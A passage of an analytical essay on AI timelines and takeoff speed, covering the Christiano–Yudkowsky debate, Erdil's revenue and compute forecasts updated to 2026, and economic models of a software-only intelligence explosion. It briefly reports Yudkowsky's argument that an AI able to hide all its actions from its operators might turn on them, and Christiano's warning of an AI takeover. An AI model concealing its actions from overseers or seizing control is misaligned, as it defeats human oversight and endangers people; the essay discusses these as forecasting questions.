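In practice, something would stop the series. But this gradual takeoff could be over in two years, and it could start whenever AI becomes good enough at research.

The argument also implies that people will see large economic effects before AGI. One section of the 2018 essay is titled "Slower takeoff means faster progress". If superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a gradual takeoff, the economy is already growing extremely fast in 2038, whereas that year might look quite ordinary before a sudden takeoff. Christiano therefore wanted people to plan for a world that was already in upheaval when AGI arrived.

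Yudkowsky thought this framing was disingenuous because it holds the date of superintelligence fixed. People who expected a slow takeoff usually expected superintelligence later too, so, counting from 2021, they were predicting a later impact. He was right that the comparison depends on holding that date fixed, and probably right about what most such people believed. But the two opinions were only correlated, and Christiano's argument does not require holding both. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* even claims that a slow takeoff is more likely if timelines are short.

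Christiano named nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception to his pattern. He thought the best argument against him was the difference between chimpanzees and humans, which have similar brains but different effects on the world. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful or doing science. AI companies will select for usefulness at every step, so their nearly human AI will not resemble a chimpanzee.

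Yudkowsky replied that the example still shows that a small design change can produce an enormous gain in generality, since a fairly small change to an ape's brain, selected for things like chipping handaxes, was enough for nuclear engineering. He argued that AI developers could come across such a design whether or not they are optimizing for usefulness. He also thought Christiano too readily assumed that a system with 95% of the technology would have a comparable share of the impact. An AI that can conceal 95% of what it does from its operators will behave itself, he argued, but one that can conceal everything may strike. Similarly, the reaction in a nuclear pile dies out at a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 and grows exponentially at 1.001.

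These are good examples of small causes with large effects, but they don't show that AI research is near such a threshold. The chimpanzee case is a single example, though it is the only one in which general intelligence has appeared.

### Christiano's dates

Christiano has rarely published probabilities for AI timelines. In October 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he gave a 15% chance by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040, to AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around a star. That is well beyond AGI, so he presumably expected AGI somewhat earlier. In August 2022, Ajeya Cotra, whose AI forecasting work many in the community relied on, had given transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. Christiano, the community's leading gradualist, therefore had timelines similar to Cotra's, perhaps a little longer, and far shorter than the centuries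 Hanson expected.

By November 2026, Christiano was warning that AIs could take over within six to twelve months. His forecasts had changed a lot, but his argument for gradual takeoff, that weaker versions of an AI would come before the powerful one, had never included a date.

Most of the community has since combined gradual takeoff with short timelines. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. Byrnes disagrees, but he concedes to Christiano that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that somebody could have made years earlier. He lists Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases among the exceptions.

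### The 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a hostile passage-by-passage commentary on the 2018 essay, then argued with Christiano in an online chat, which MIRI published with its other conversations from that year. Each thought the other's view had already made bad predictions.

Yudkowsky often used AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the top Go player Lee Sedol in 2016, as an example of a discontinuity. Christiano answered that few people had worked on Go programs before, and that progress naturally jumps when a large lab takes over from individual programmers. In a second chat, with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano at first put AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, about five years ahead of the trend. Then he noted that Go programs had been gaining around 200 Elo rating points a year, and that AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012,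 which meant sixteen years of progress in roughly five. After allowing for better hardware and flaws in the ratings, he settled on about ten years ahead and agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5".

So a field can jump ten years ahead of its trend when hardly anyone has been investing in it. The two men disagreed about whether AGI would come from such a field. Christiano described their disagreement as a difference between "innovation" and "industry". The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had little effect until people made it much better, and by then there was an industry with many competitors. Even the atomic bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that already accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. Yudkowsky thought AGI would be more like the Wrights' aeroplane, a strange prototype from a part of the field that investors had neglected,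 but that it could end the world before anyone turned it into a product.

Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, but he and Yudkowsky struggled to find a question they disagreed on, partly because Yudkowsky did not expect AI to suddenly make much money. Yudkowsky thought regulation would keep self-driving cars off the roads and AI-built houses off the market, so world output would stay on trend until AI killed everyone. Christiano had assumed that someone who believed in sudden leaps in AI would also predict sudden leaps in income, which would have been the easiest difference to measure.

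Christiano and Yudkowsky tried forecasting the growth of OpenAI's Codex, an early programming assistant. Christiano guessed that it would ramp up quickly to something under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two. A forecast that wide is hard to bet against and hard to credit afterwards. The difficulty of crediting it annoyed Christiano, because Yudkowsky kept saying that AlphaGo and GPT-3 had caught people like Christiano off guard.

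The best economic test Christiano and Yudkowsky found was whether world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Christiano thought this very likely. Yudkowsky doubted it, and said that 10% growth plainly caused by AI would sound much more like Christiano's view coming true. But if Yudkowsky was right, the bet could pay out only when the world ended. In the comments, they eventually found a question with a deadline, when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky gave the higher chance of an early win.

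Christiano and Yudkowsky continued their discussion that autumn but settled little. In October, Yudkowsky offered a small piece of evidence for Christiano's side. Two weeks later, they discussed EfficientZero, a program said to learn Atari games from only 100,000 frames. Yudkowsky thought that this claim, if true, would directly falsify Christiano's view.

### How gradual were 2025 and 2026?

Christiano's forecast about investment has held up well so far. In 2021 he estimated that about $10 billion a year was being spent on AI research, and he expected something more like trillions before AGI, with soaring valuations and buyers bidding up the price of computing equipment. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. In 2026 the industry is investing perhaps $600 billion in data centres and other equipment, according to Wiblin, though that is still short of trillions.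 The rent for an AI chip first sold in 2022 has risen by half since December 2025.

Christiano wrongly expected competition to erode the huge markup of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and its shares to fall behind those of other companies exposed to AI. Instead, Nvidia became one of the most valuable companies in the world, which shows that a single firm can keep a long lead even in an industry that attracts heavy investment.

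Measured AI capability has mostly risen smoothly. Wiblin prefers the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about forty benchmarks. The index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 until September 2024, when the first reasoning models arrived. It has risen two to three times faster since then, but no project has jumped far above the trend.

The usefulness of AI agents increased less smoothly. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called them slop, and two months later he compared them to an alien tool. Wiblin thinks more data and computing power had gradually made errors at each step rarer, until delegating a long task was quicker than doing it oneself. If so, Christiano and Yudkowsky can both cite the episode as support. The underlying progress was continuous, as Christiano expected, but a small improvement made a large practical difference once it crossed a threshold, which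 is the kind of thing Yudkowsky kept warning about.

AI revenue has risen much faster than Christiano guessed. Five annual doublings from $10 million would give $320 million. By May 2026 Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of $47 billion a year, and one percent of that would already be above his curve. Over the six months to July, the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI grew fast enough to multiply by eight in a year. Revenue is a poor measure of output, and it can't keep growing this fast for long. But eight is well above three, so if AI output grew at that pace until it rivalled human output, takeoff would be smooth and also fast by the 2018 definition.

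World output still seems to be growing at about its usual rate. Wiblin expects the two companies to reach a combined $200 billion a year by the end of 2026, which is less than 0.2% of a world economy of over $110 trillion. There has not yet been a year of 10% growth, let alone a four-year doubling. This is consistent with Christiano's view, since in the tripling example the economy also looks nearly normal until a few years before the end. But if AGI is close, there is less and less time for a slow takeoff. A four-year doubling that began in January 2027 would finish at the end of 2030, and much of the community now expects AGI by then.

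It is also hard to reconcile with Christiano's own warning. If AIs did take over in 2027, they would do so while world economic output was still on trend, which is how Yudkowsky said a takeover would happen.

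## Ege Erdil's case for a twenty-year median

Ege Erdil agrees with Christiano that AI will eventually make the world economy grow explosively, but he expects this much later. In April 2025, his median estimate for the full automation of remote work was about twenty years away, and he gave it only a 30% chance of happening within ten. He based these estimates mostly on amounts of money and numbers of computer chips, so his calculations are fairly easy to redo with figures from late 2026.

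### The 2023 dialogue with Kokotajlo and Cotra

In 2023, Habryka brought Erdil together with Daniel Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra for a three-hour written debate, *AI Timelines*. Each gave a median estimate of how long it would be before AI could do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo said 4 years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40.

Kokotajlo and Cotra both used a model that estimates how much computing power it takes to train AGI, with better algorithms reducing the amount, and when somebody will be able to afford it. Erdil had worked on versions of this model, and said that if he fully believed it he would more or less agree with Cotra. But he gave only a 50% chance that in thirty years he would look back and think it had captured most of what mattered. If it had not, he saw no other clear path to AGI, so he expected the long wait that is normal for a technology nobody has a plan for.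 He therefore gave a one in three chance that AGI would take more than 75 years, and a one in five chance that it would take more than 175. When Kokotajlo asked why the engineering problems Erdil thought remained should take thirty years rather than three or three hundred, Erdil said he was essentially stating the odds at which he would bet.

Kokotajlo and Cotra disagreed mainly about how much friction would limit the gains from AI engineers. Kokotajlo, then on an OpenAI team that made models more capable, thought an AI engineer working at ten times human speed would let the company move about ten times faster. Cotra expected that fitting the first such engineers into real work would take a long time. She also saw only about a 25% chance that AI would replace remote workers in the next few years, while companies could still scale up quickly by spending more on readily available chips. After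 that, they would have to wait for new chip factories.

Erdil and Kokotajlo also argued about how to allow for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. Erdil multiplied his estimates. Kokotajlo preferred to add about three years, because he thought the law applies to plans made of imagined steps and not to trends. He said nobody halves the slope of Moore's law to allow for delays, though Erdil later made a similar adjustment to the trend in NVIDIA's revenue.

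Erdil and Cotra agreed that AI models were bad at transfer, which means applying what they have learned to situations unlike their training. Humans can do this, as brains that evolved for hunting antelope can also run companies. Cotra thought AI could speed up research without this ability, since developers could train it directly on engineering until it had instincts for code like a grizzly bear's instincts for catching salmon. Erdil thought poor transfer was one of the main reasons AI would not soon transform the economy. He said he would move his forecast much closer to Cotra's if an AI that had never seen a first-person shooter could play one decently after an hour of practice.

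Kokotajlo then sketched a scenario and asked how likely each of them would consider AGI by 2027 at each stage. He meant it as a thought experiment, though his median was only a year after the scenario's end.

| What has happened | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a better model can work a computer from screenshots | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Late 2024: it becomes an agent that people leave running in the background | 65% | 37% | 12% |
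| Early 2025: a bigger model plays some games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Late 2025: a model keeps learning from its customers, and AI researchers are about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: the next version does basically all the research at its company | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Erdil goes from 30% to 95% at the last stage because he found it hard to imagine an AI that could do all the work of an AI company without being AGI, though Cotra found it easy. Erdil agreed that if the AI could do only the research, he might hardly change his mind.

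He also described his own median future, in which training runs would grow to between 10^28 and 10^30 operations over five to ten years and then run into shortages. AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in perhaps five years, and in ten years a single AI company might earn around $30 billion a year. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reviewed the dialogue in early 2025 and calculated that OpenAI was on course to reach that revenue in 2026. Anthropic had passed that annual rate by May 2026. Erdil had already conceded that revenue struck him more than any other part of the record, and had cut his median from 40 years to 30.

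### Twenty trillion dollars a year

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) asks people who expect AGI soon which trend they are extrapolating. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do. Extrapolating labour's share of the American economy would put AGI a century or more away. People mostly seem to extrapolate how impressive the models are, but nobody knows how impressive a model must be to do most office jobs.

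He prefers revenue, and NVIDIA's in particular, because the company reports it every quarter and sells to nearly everyone who builds AI. To turn revenue into a date, he needs to know how much of it would correspond to full automation. About 60% of American output goes to labour, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages. With output at around $27 trillion a year,

27 × 0.60 × 0.46 ≈ $7.4 trillion

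The United States makes up about a quarter of the world economy, so worldwide wages for such work would be four times as much, or about $30 trillion. Other countries have fewer jobs of this kind, so Erdil lowers the estimate to $20 trillion.

He then extends NVIDIA's revenue to that level in three ways. If it keeps growing by the same percentage, it gets there in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 it had been growing in a straight line, with each quarter adding about $20 billion to the annual rate, and on that line it would take centuries. Erdil thought this clearly too pessimistic. He chose a curve in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. (On a straight line, it falls by half.)

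His main precedent is the internet. Internet companies' revenue doubled about every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. Since 2000 it has doubled at most twice more, after inflation. Erdil thinks AI can avoid a similar slowdown only when it has automated so much of the economy that its own output pays for more chips, factories and power plants. He doubts that AI research alone could start such a loop, so he thinks nothing is likely to prevent the slowdown before broad automation.

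### The same sum in late 2026

NVIDIA's revenue growth has since sped up, though Erdil expected it to slow as revenue rose. NVIDIA (2025) reported revenue of $57.0 billion for the quarter to October 2025, 62% more than a year earlier. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, revenue was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

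The newest quarter gives an annual rate of $463 billion, which has to double 5.4 times to reach $20 trillion. At the current pace that takes 5.3 years, until early 2032. For the slowing curves, let T be the present doubling time in years (0.98), N the number of doublings left, and s the share of the growth rate that disappears with each doubling. If it disappears smoothly,

years left = T × (k^N − 1) / ln k, where k = 1/(1 − s)

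| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Years to $20 trillion | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2032 |
| 10% | 7 | 2034 |
| 20% | 10 | 2037 |
| 30% (Erdil's choice) | 16 | 2043 |
| 40% | 29 | 2055 |
| 50% (a straight line) | 59 | 2086 |

If the growth rate instead drops in steps, once after each full doubling, Erdil's 30% gives 14 years.

The assumed slowdown accounts for almost all of the gap between 2032 and 2043. Erdil wrote that the exact figure of 30% matters for the date but not for the conclusion, because any slowdown at all would make timelines multi-decade. This was not quite right even then, since a 10% slowdown per doubling would have led to $20 trillion in about 11 years, starting from NVIDIA's October 2024 revenue and initially doubling once a year. Starting from today's revenue, even a 20% slowdown per doubling would not push the date into the 2040s.

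The forecast also changes quickly when the slowdown doesn't arrive. The 30% curve reaches $20 trillion around 2058 if it starts from October 2024, but in 2043 if it starts two years later. (Erdil's own median was earlier than 2058, presumably because he also gave some weight to growth not slowing.) Starting just one quarter earlier also changes the date. NVIDIA (2026) reported $96.2 billion for the three months to July, up 106% on the year, and from that figure the curve takes nearly 18 years, reaching $20 trillion in 2044.

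Still, no company can double every year for long, and Erdil is surely right that growth this fast usually ends. The dispute is over when it will end. If NVIDIA kept up its present pace, it would pass $800 billion in the second half of 2027. The whole internet industry had reached that figure in 2000, though inflation has since made it a smaller sum. There may already be a hint of a slowdown. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) gives the company's forecast for the next quarter as $130 billion, which is 12% growth, down from 20% the quarter before. Four quarters at that rate would amount to 59% growth a year, but companies tend to forecast cautiously.

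A commenter on Sharmake's Effective Altruism Forum repost of the essay objected to using NVIDIA's revenue at all, because it measures the resources going into AI, not what AI produces. This is a serious problem for the geometric forecast too. If investors buy chips in the hope of AGI, revenue can grow very quickly without AI doing anybody's job. Another commenter attributed the growth so far to chipmakers moving capacity from other customers to AI companies, and expected this to run out between 2027 and 2033.

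### As much computing power as all human brains

Erdil's other calculation starts from the brain. He had defended this kind of reasoning a month earlier in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), which argued that forecasters who extrapolate from AI's present abilities miss the tasks it cannot yet do at all. His examples included Hanson's 2012 survey of AI veterans and a 2016 list of what AI could and could not do, which had no entry for programming, mathematics or answering questions. For tasks still out of reach, he prefers to ask what resources the human brain needs.

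Erdil assumed that a brain does about 10^15 operations a second. A thirty-year-old has lived about 10^9 seconds, so a human education takes about 10^24 operations, which AI companies passed around 2023. They still lacked an algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one with at most 10^45 operations of search. Erdil supposed that the amount needed was equally likely to be any power of ten between what humanity had already used, perhaps 10^30, and that maximum. A thousand times more computation by 2030 would cover three of those fifteen powers of ten, giving a 20% chance of finding such an algorithm. He halved this to allow for the possibility that the whole approach is wrong, and added that companies could also make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

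In the April essay he asks when there will be enough chips to do the work. If prices keep falling as they have, a dollar in twenty years will buy about 3 × 10^20 operations. Suppose the world then spends $10 trillion a year on computing for AI, which he calls generous. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so

(10^13 × 3 × 10^20) / (3 × 10^7) = 10^26 operations a second

Erdil considers the date when AI has ten times the computing power of all human brains together a good default for when AI work becomes more important than human work. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, eight billion brains have about 10^25 FLOP/s. At the end of 2024, all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips provided about 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, equal to 4 million brains.

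The price assumption is fairly modest. Renting an H100, an NVIDIA chip that does about 10^15 operations a second, cost around $2 an hour in 2025, so a dollar bought roughly 2 × 10^18 operations. To reach Erdil's figure for 2045, the price of an operation would have to halve about every two years and nine months.

Comparing AI with every brain in the world is harder to defend. Erdil wants to date the automation of remote work, but the world's eight billion people include children, pensioners and farmers, and even office workers spend most of the week on other things. If remote work occupies a tenth of the world's brains for a quarter of the time, AI would need only one-fortieth of the computing power to replace it. That difference is more than five doublings and could bring his date forward by many years.

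### Moravec's paradox and the income of a chip

The comparison with brains makes sense only if AI needs about as much computing power as a person does for the same job. Most chatbot users would guess that it needs far less, since a model can write a page in seconds. Erdil answers with Moravec's paradox, the observation that what evolution made easy for humans is hard for machines, and the reverse. People usually take the paradox as a claim about which jobs AI can do, but Erdil uses it to predict how much computing power those jobs will need.

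The brain did not evolve to do arithmetic, and computers are perhaps billions of times faster at it. Erdil thinks they are only a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of web research and report writing that OpenAI's Deep Research does. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking, and eventually disappear, as AI moves towards tasks that brains are good at. Reasoning models and agents already fit this pattern, because they produce a lot of hidden text for each step.

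The paradox doesn't favour late dates for every kind of work, though. In the March essay, Erdil used it to argue that AI should be well suited to science, since humans have no highly evolved talent for scientific reasoning. Somebody who accepts this might expect AI to be cost-effective at AI research long before it is cost-effective at managing a hotel. Erdil answered in April that a researcher's job is messy and involves much more than writing code and reasoning about experiments.

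He also checked his cost estimate against what AI earns. In early 2025 the world's AI chips could do the work of a few million H100s, and the AI industry's revenue was a few tens of billions of dollars a year. This comes to about $10,000 a year for each H100-equivalent, roughly the average person's economic output. The figure had not risen since ChatGPT came out, although the models had become far better, so all the growth in revenue had come from running more chips. Erdil saw no reason for it to rise much before the economy as a whole was automated, and would not have been surprised if it fell.

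Updating this takes some guesswork. NVIDIA has sold about $450 billion of data-centre equipment since the end of 2024, when Erdil's count was about 4 million H100s. If those chips cost around $150 billion, $450 billion would have bought another 12 million at the same price, or the equivalent of 24 million if a dollar now buys twice as much computing. Dividing Wiblin's figure of $200 billion a year in revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the total number of chips gives between $7,000 and $13,000 per H100-equivalent. This estimate leaves out other companies' AI revenue and chips not made by NVIDIA, but it suggests that revenue has grown about tenfold while revenue per chip has hardly changed, which fits Erdil's prediction well.

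It is less clear what this proves. One reply to the essay pointed out that any market for computing power tends to push a chip's earnings towards its price. At $2 an hour, an H100 costs about $17,500 a year to rent. If companies can keep buying chips at about that price, they will add them until the last one barely pays for itself. Average revenue will then stay low however capable the models are, and the value will go to customers. In any rich country, a human worker costs far more per hour than a chip, so a constant $10,000 is consistent with AI doing very valuable work cheaply as well as with AI doing little. The rise in rents for older chips since December 2025 suggests that the work is becoming more valuable.

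With the same guesses, the world now has 16 to 28 million H100-equivalents, so all human brains together still have about 300 to 500 times as much computing power. If the number of chips keeps growing as fast as it has since the end of 2024, chips will catch up between 2032 and 2035. The revenue comparison gives similar dates, and both reach 2045 only if the build-out slows.

### AIs that are faster and smarter than people

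Greenblatt's main objection is that Erdil leaves out AIs that are much faster and smarter than any human. Greenblatt imagines a civilisation whose cleverest person is only as clever as today's average person, and where everyone thinks fifty times more slowly than we do. It would surely invent things much more slowly than ours. So, he argues, a civilisation with hundreds of thousands of AIs that think fifty times faster than people, and are far cleverer than the best of them, should invent things much more quickly.

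Erdil expects that when AIs first automate remote work, they will be no smarter or faster than people at most jobs, because computing power will be scarce. Greenblatt replies that nobody would spread scarce computing power evenly over all jobs. Companies can already pay extra to run a model more than ten times faster. The world will have enough chips to run fast, excellent AIs in the few places where speed and talent are most valuable, such as AI research, long before it has enough to replace every accountant. By the time AIs replace accountants, they would probably be very superhuman.

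Erdil partly anticipated this. He granted that AI might first replace the most productive workers instead of average ones, but answered that such advantages already exist and have not made AI more productive per chip. This answer is weak if chip prices are what hold down revenue per chip. His better defence is that research needs experiments as well as thought, so fast thinkers would spend their time waiting for chips. If he is right, Greenblatt's AIs will make a difference in only a few fields, and a forecast based on the whole economy is sensible. Otherwise, the total number of brains matters little, because a few million H100s would already be plenty.

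### Does revenue lag behind what AI can do?

In the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo argued that revenue lags behind AI progress. He thought that if AI stopped improving that day, people would still spend years finding new products to build with the existing models, and AI revenue would grow perhaps a hundredfold by 2030. But AI companies can use a new model internally before anybody has built a product around it. On this view, AI could automate research while its revenue is still a small fraction of the world's wages.

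Another reply to the essay argued against Erdil using AI companies' revenue, which was then about $20 billion a year and tripling annually. If the companies keep a tenth of the value they create, automating $20 trillion of work would bring them $2 trillion a year, which they would reach in late 2029 at that growth rate. The writer put the chance of such growth lasting that long at about 30%. If Wiblin's figure of $200 billion is right, revenue has grown tenfold in under two years and would need to grow tenfold again to reach $2 trillion, which would happen in early 2029 if it kept tripling annually.

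Erdil's own threshold has the same weakness. NVIDIA would earn $20 trillion from automated remote work only if employers spent every dollar they used to pay in wages on its chips. If the threshold were a tenth of that, $2 trillion, even the curve that slows by 30% would reach it around the end of 2029. A tenth is only a guess, but the choice of threshold matters about as much as the choice of slowdown, and Erdil spent much less time defending the threshold.

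His opponents have since started using revenue in their own forecasts. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made it one of three ways to estimate when its Automated Coder will arrive. The group relates the leading AI company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has been rising about 15 points a year. So far, revenue has grown tenfold with every 15-point rise. The group acknowledges that revenue also depends on other factors, such as how much computing power a company devotes to customers and the margin it charges. Like Erdil, the group assumes that revenue growth will slow. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the group used five- to sevenfold. Its dates are still much earlier than his because it assumes AI will speed up its own development and is forecasting only an AI programmer.

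Some people who expect AGI much sooner than Erdil are closer to him than the medians suggest. One such reader gave full automation of remote work a 65 to 70% chance within ten years, against Erdil's 30%, and thought the two forecasts recommended quite similar actions. They differed more over the next three years, for which the reader gave a 25 to 30% chance and Erdil presumably a very small one.

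Most forecasters have since moved away from Erdil's forecast. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks a group of well-known forecasters that includes Erdil, and everyone in it who published a new date between January and April 2026 chose an earlier one. Erdil does not seem to have published a new median in 2026. His essay cited NVIDIA's falling growth rates as a reason to expect a slowdown, but those rates have since risen, so his method would now give an earlier date.

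## The bottleneck argument against a software-only intelligence explosion

Erdil's dates assume that AI will need far more revenue and computing power than it has today before it can transform the economy. Most people with shorter timelines think AI can skip much of that wait by improving itself. Once AI can do AI research, they argue, it will find better algorithms, which will make it a better researcher, and so on. If this process runs away while the stock of chips stays nearly fixed, it is a software-only intelligence explosion. Nobody has to build a chip factory first, so it could take months. AI 2027 needs something of this kind to get from human-level AI to superintelligence in well under a year. (Steven Byrnes also expects a very fast takeoff, but from a new kind of algorithm.)

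Erdil thinks a software-only explosion is unlikely. In April 2025 he gave about a 10% chance that, in the next decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. He called his arguments "not very strong" and said that if they failed, an explosion would be about as likely as not.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fizzles

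*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) explains the loop with a toy model. A fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling requires six papers, which two AIs write in three months, and the one after that requires eighteen, which four AIs write in four and a half months. Progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

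Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 50% more papers than the one before. The doublings then take 2, 1.5, 1.1 months and so on. These add up to eight months, at which point the toy model predicts infinite progress. In reality, some physical limit would stop it earlier.

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The outcome depends on whether each doubling needs more or less than twice as much research as the last, since the number of researchers doubles each time. Economists capture this in a number called the returns to research, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling then takes

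2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. If r is below 1, it slows down, although it can still be fast for a while. With r at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, the second takes 41 days, and software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year.

*Estimating Idea Production*, a 2024 paper by Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, surveys methods for estimating this number. The basic approach compares how fast software efficiency and research effort have grown, measuring effort by the number of researchers in a field. Eth and Davidson report these central estimates from Epoch.

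| Field | r | Each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 19% longer |
| Linear programming, a standard method of optimization | 1.1 | 6% shorter |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 18% shorter |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed to learn by trial and error) | 1.6 | 23% shorter |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 39% shorter |

Eth and Davidson put most weight on image recognition, as the field closest to modern AI, and conclude that r is probably above 1. But the 90% range for image recognition runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so the data are also consistent with r below 1. Epoch's researchers concluded that an explosion was about as likely as not if research needed only researchers. Erdil's main objection is to the assumption that research needs nothing else.

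### Experiments, data and the rest of a researcher's job

Erdil and Matthew Barnett set out the objection in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. AI researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work, and experiments need chips. If thinking and experiments complement each other, then adding researchers to a fixed stock of chips soon stops helping. They point out that AI has had the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest improvement in software of any software field they know of, both at three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, though they admit it doesn't show how far clever researchers could do without experiments.

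They also argue that people have been automating parts of research for decades, with software libraries, laboratory equipment and, recently, AI programming tools, without an explosion in scientific progress. Data could be a bottleneck too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a Mechanize essay by Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu among its sources for this concern.

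The third part of the objection is that a researcher's job takes more than abstract reasoning. Erdil and Barnett judged that an AI with only that ability could perform six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and only one of the five most important. They argue that by the time AI can do the whole job, it will already have automated most ordinary office work. This argument is stronger for medicine than for AI research, which is done entirely on computers. But AI research also involves more than coding. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks in six categories, and rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

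### How much can thinking replace chips?

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Economists often assume that it stays the same however much of each input there is, which gives this formula for research output Y:

Y = (w·K^ρ + (1 − w)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is computing power for experiments, L is research effort by humans and AIs, and w is the weight on computing power. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = K^w · L^(1 − w).) Suppose the weights are equal, the number of chips stays at 1, and AI multiplies research effort by 1,000. With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1, so

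Y = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1000) ≈ 2

A thousand times as much thinking only doubles the pace of progress. Here is the same calculation for other elasticities, with the fastest pace that any amount of thinking could produce.

| Elasticity | Output with 1,000 times the research effort | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 266 | None |

Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, so they used one from American manufacturing, where the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7. They concluded that a software-only explosion would stall before efficiency had improved even tenfold.

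The weights also matter, and there is no strong reason to think they are equal. If a company spends its research budget sensibly, the weight on an input should be roughly its share of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If computing power makes up the other two-thirds, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.7 drops from 5 to 2.6. If computing power makes up only a quarter, the ceiling rises to 25.

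Bottlenecks also change the condition for acceleration, which Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* for different values of the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 1, r only has to be above 1, as in the toy model. If it is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r has to be above 2, and only the logic solvers in the earlier table would meet that condition. If it is below 1, growth can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one so much easier that a fixed team of humans would eventually have caused an explosion anyway. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, so whether an explosion can happen depends on the elasticity.

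### Two answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure it. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by using far more of it per employee, this suggests that chips can stand in for people. The equation they fitted was

ln(computing power per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of computing power)

"Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?" uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It estimates that the elasticity of substitution between cognitive labor and computing power is 2.58, which means that each can replace the other very easily and a software-only intelligence explosion is possible.

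But as AI models grow, useful experiments may have to grow too. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The cost of such an experiment has risen faster than wages. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinkers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

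The data are too thin to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, a ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio does no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but if the true ratio changed a lot over the years, both estimates could be wrong.

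The assumption is a particular problem for the second version. Its equation includes training compute as an explanatory variable, but research compute is training compute divided by three, so the same numbers appear on both sides. Once they cancel, the regression measures how headcount varies with wages and prices, so its almost perfect fit is not much evidence about experiments.

The first version has problems too. Its estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of computing power. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold at which an explosion becomes plausible.

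### Forethought's reply

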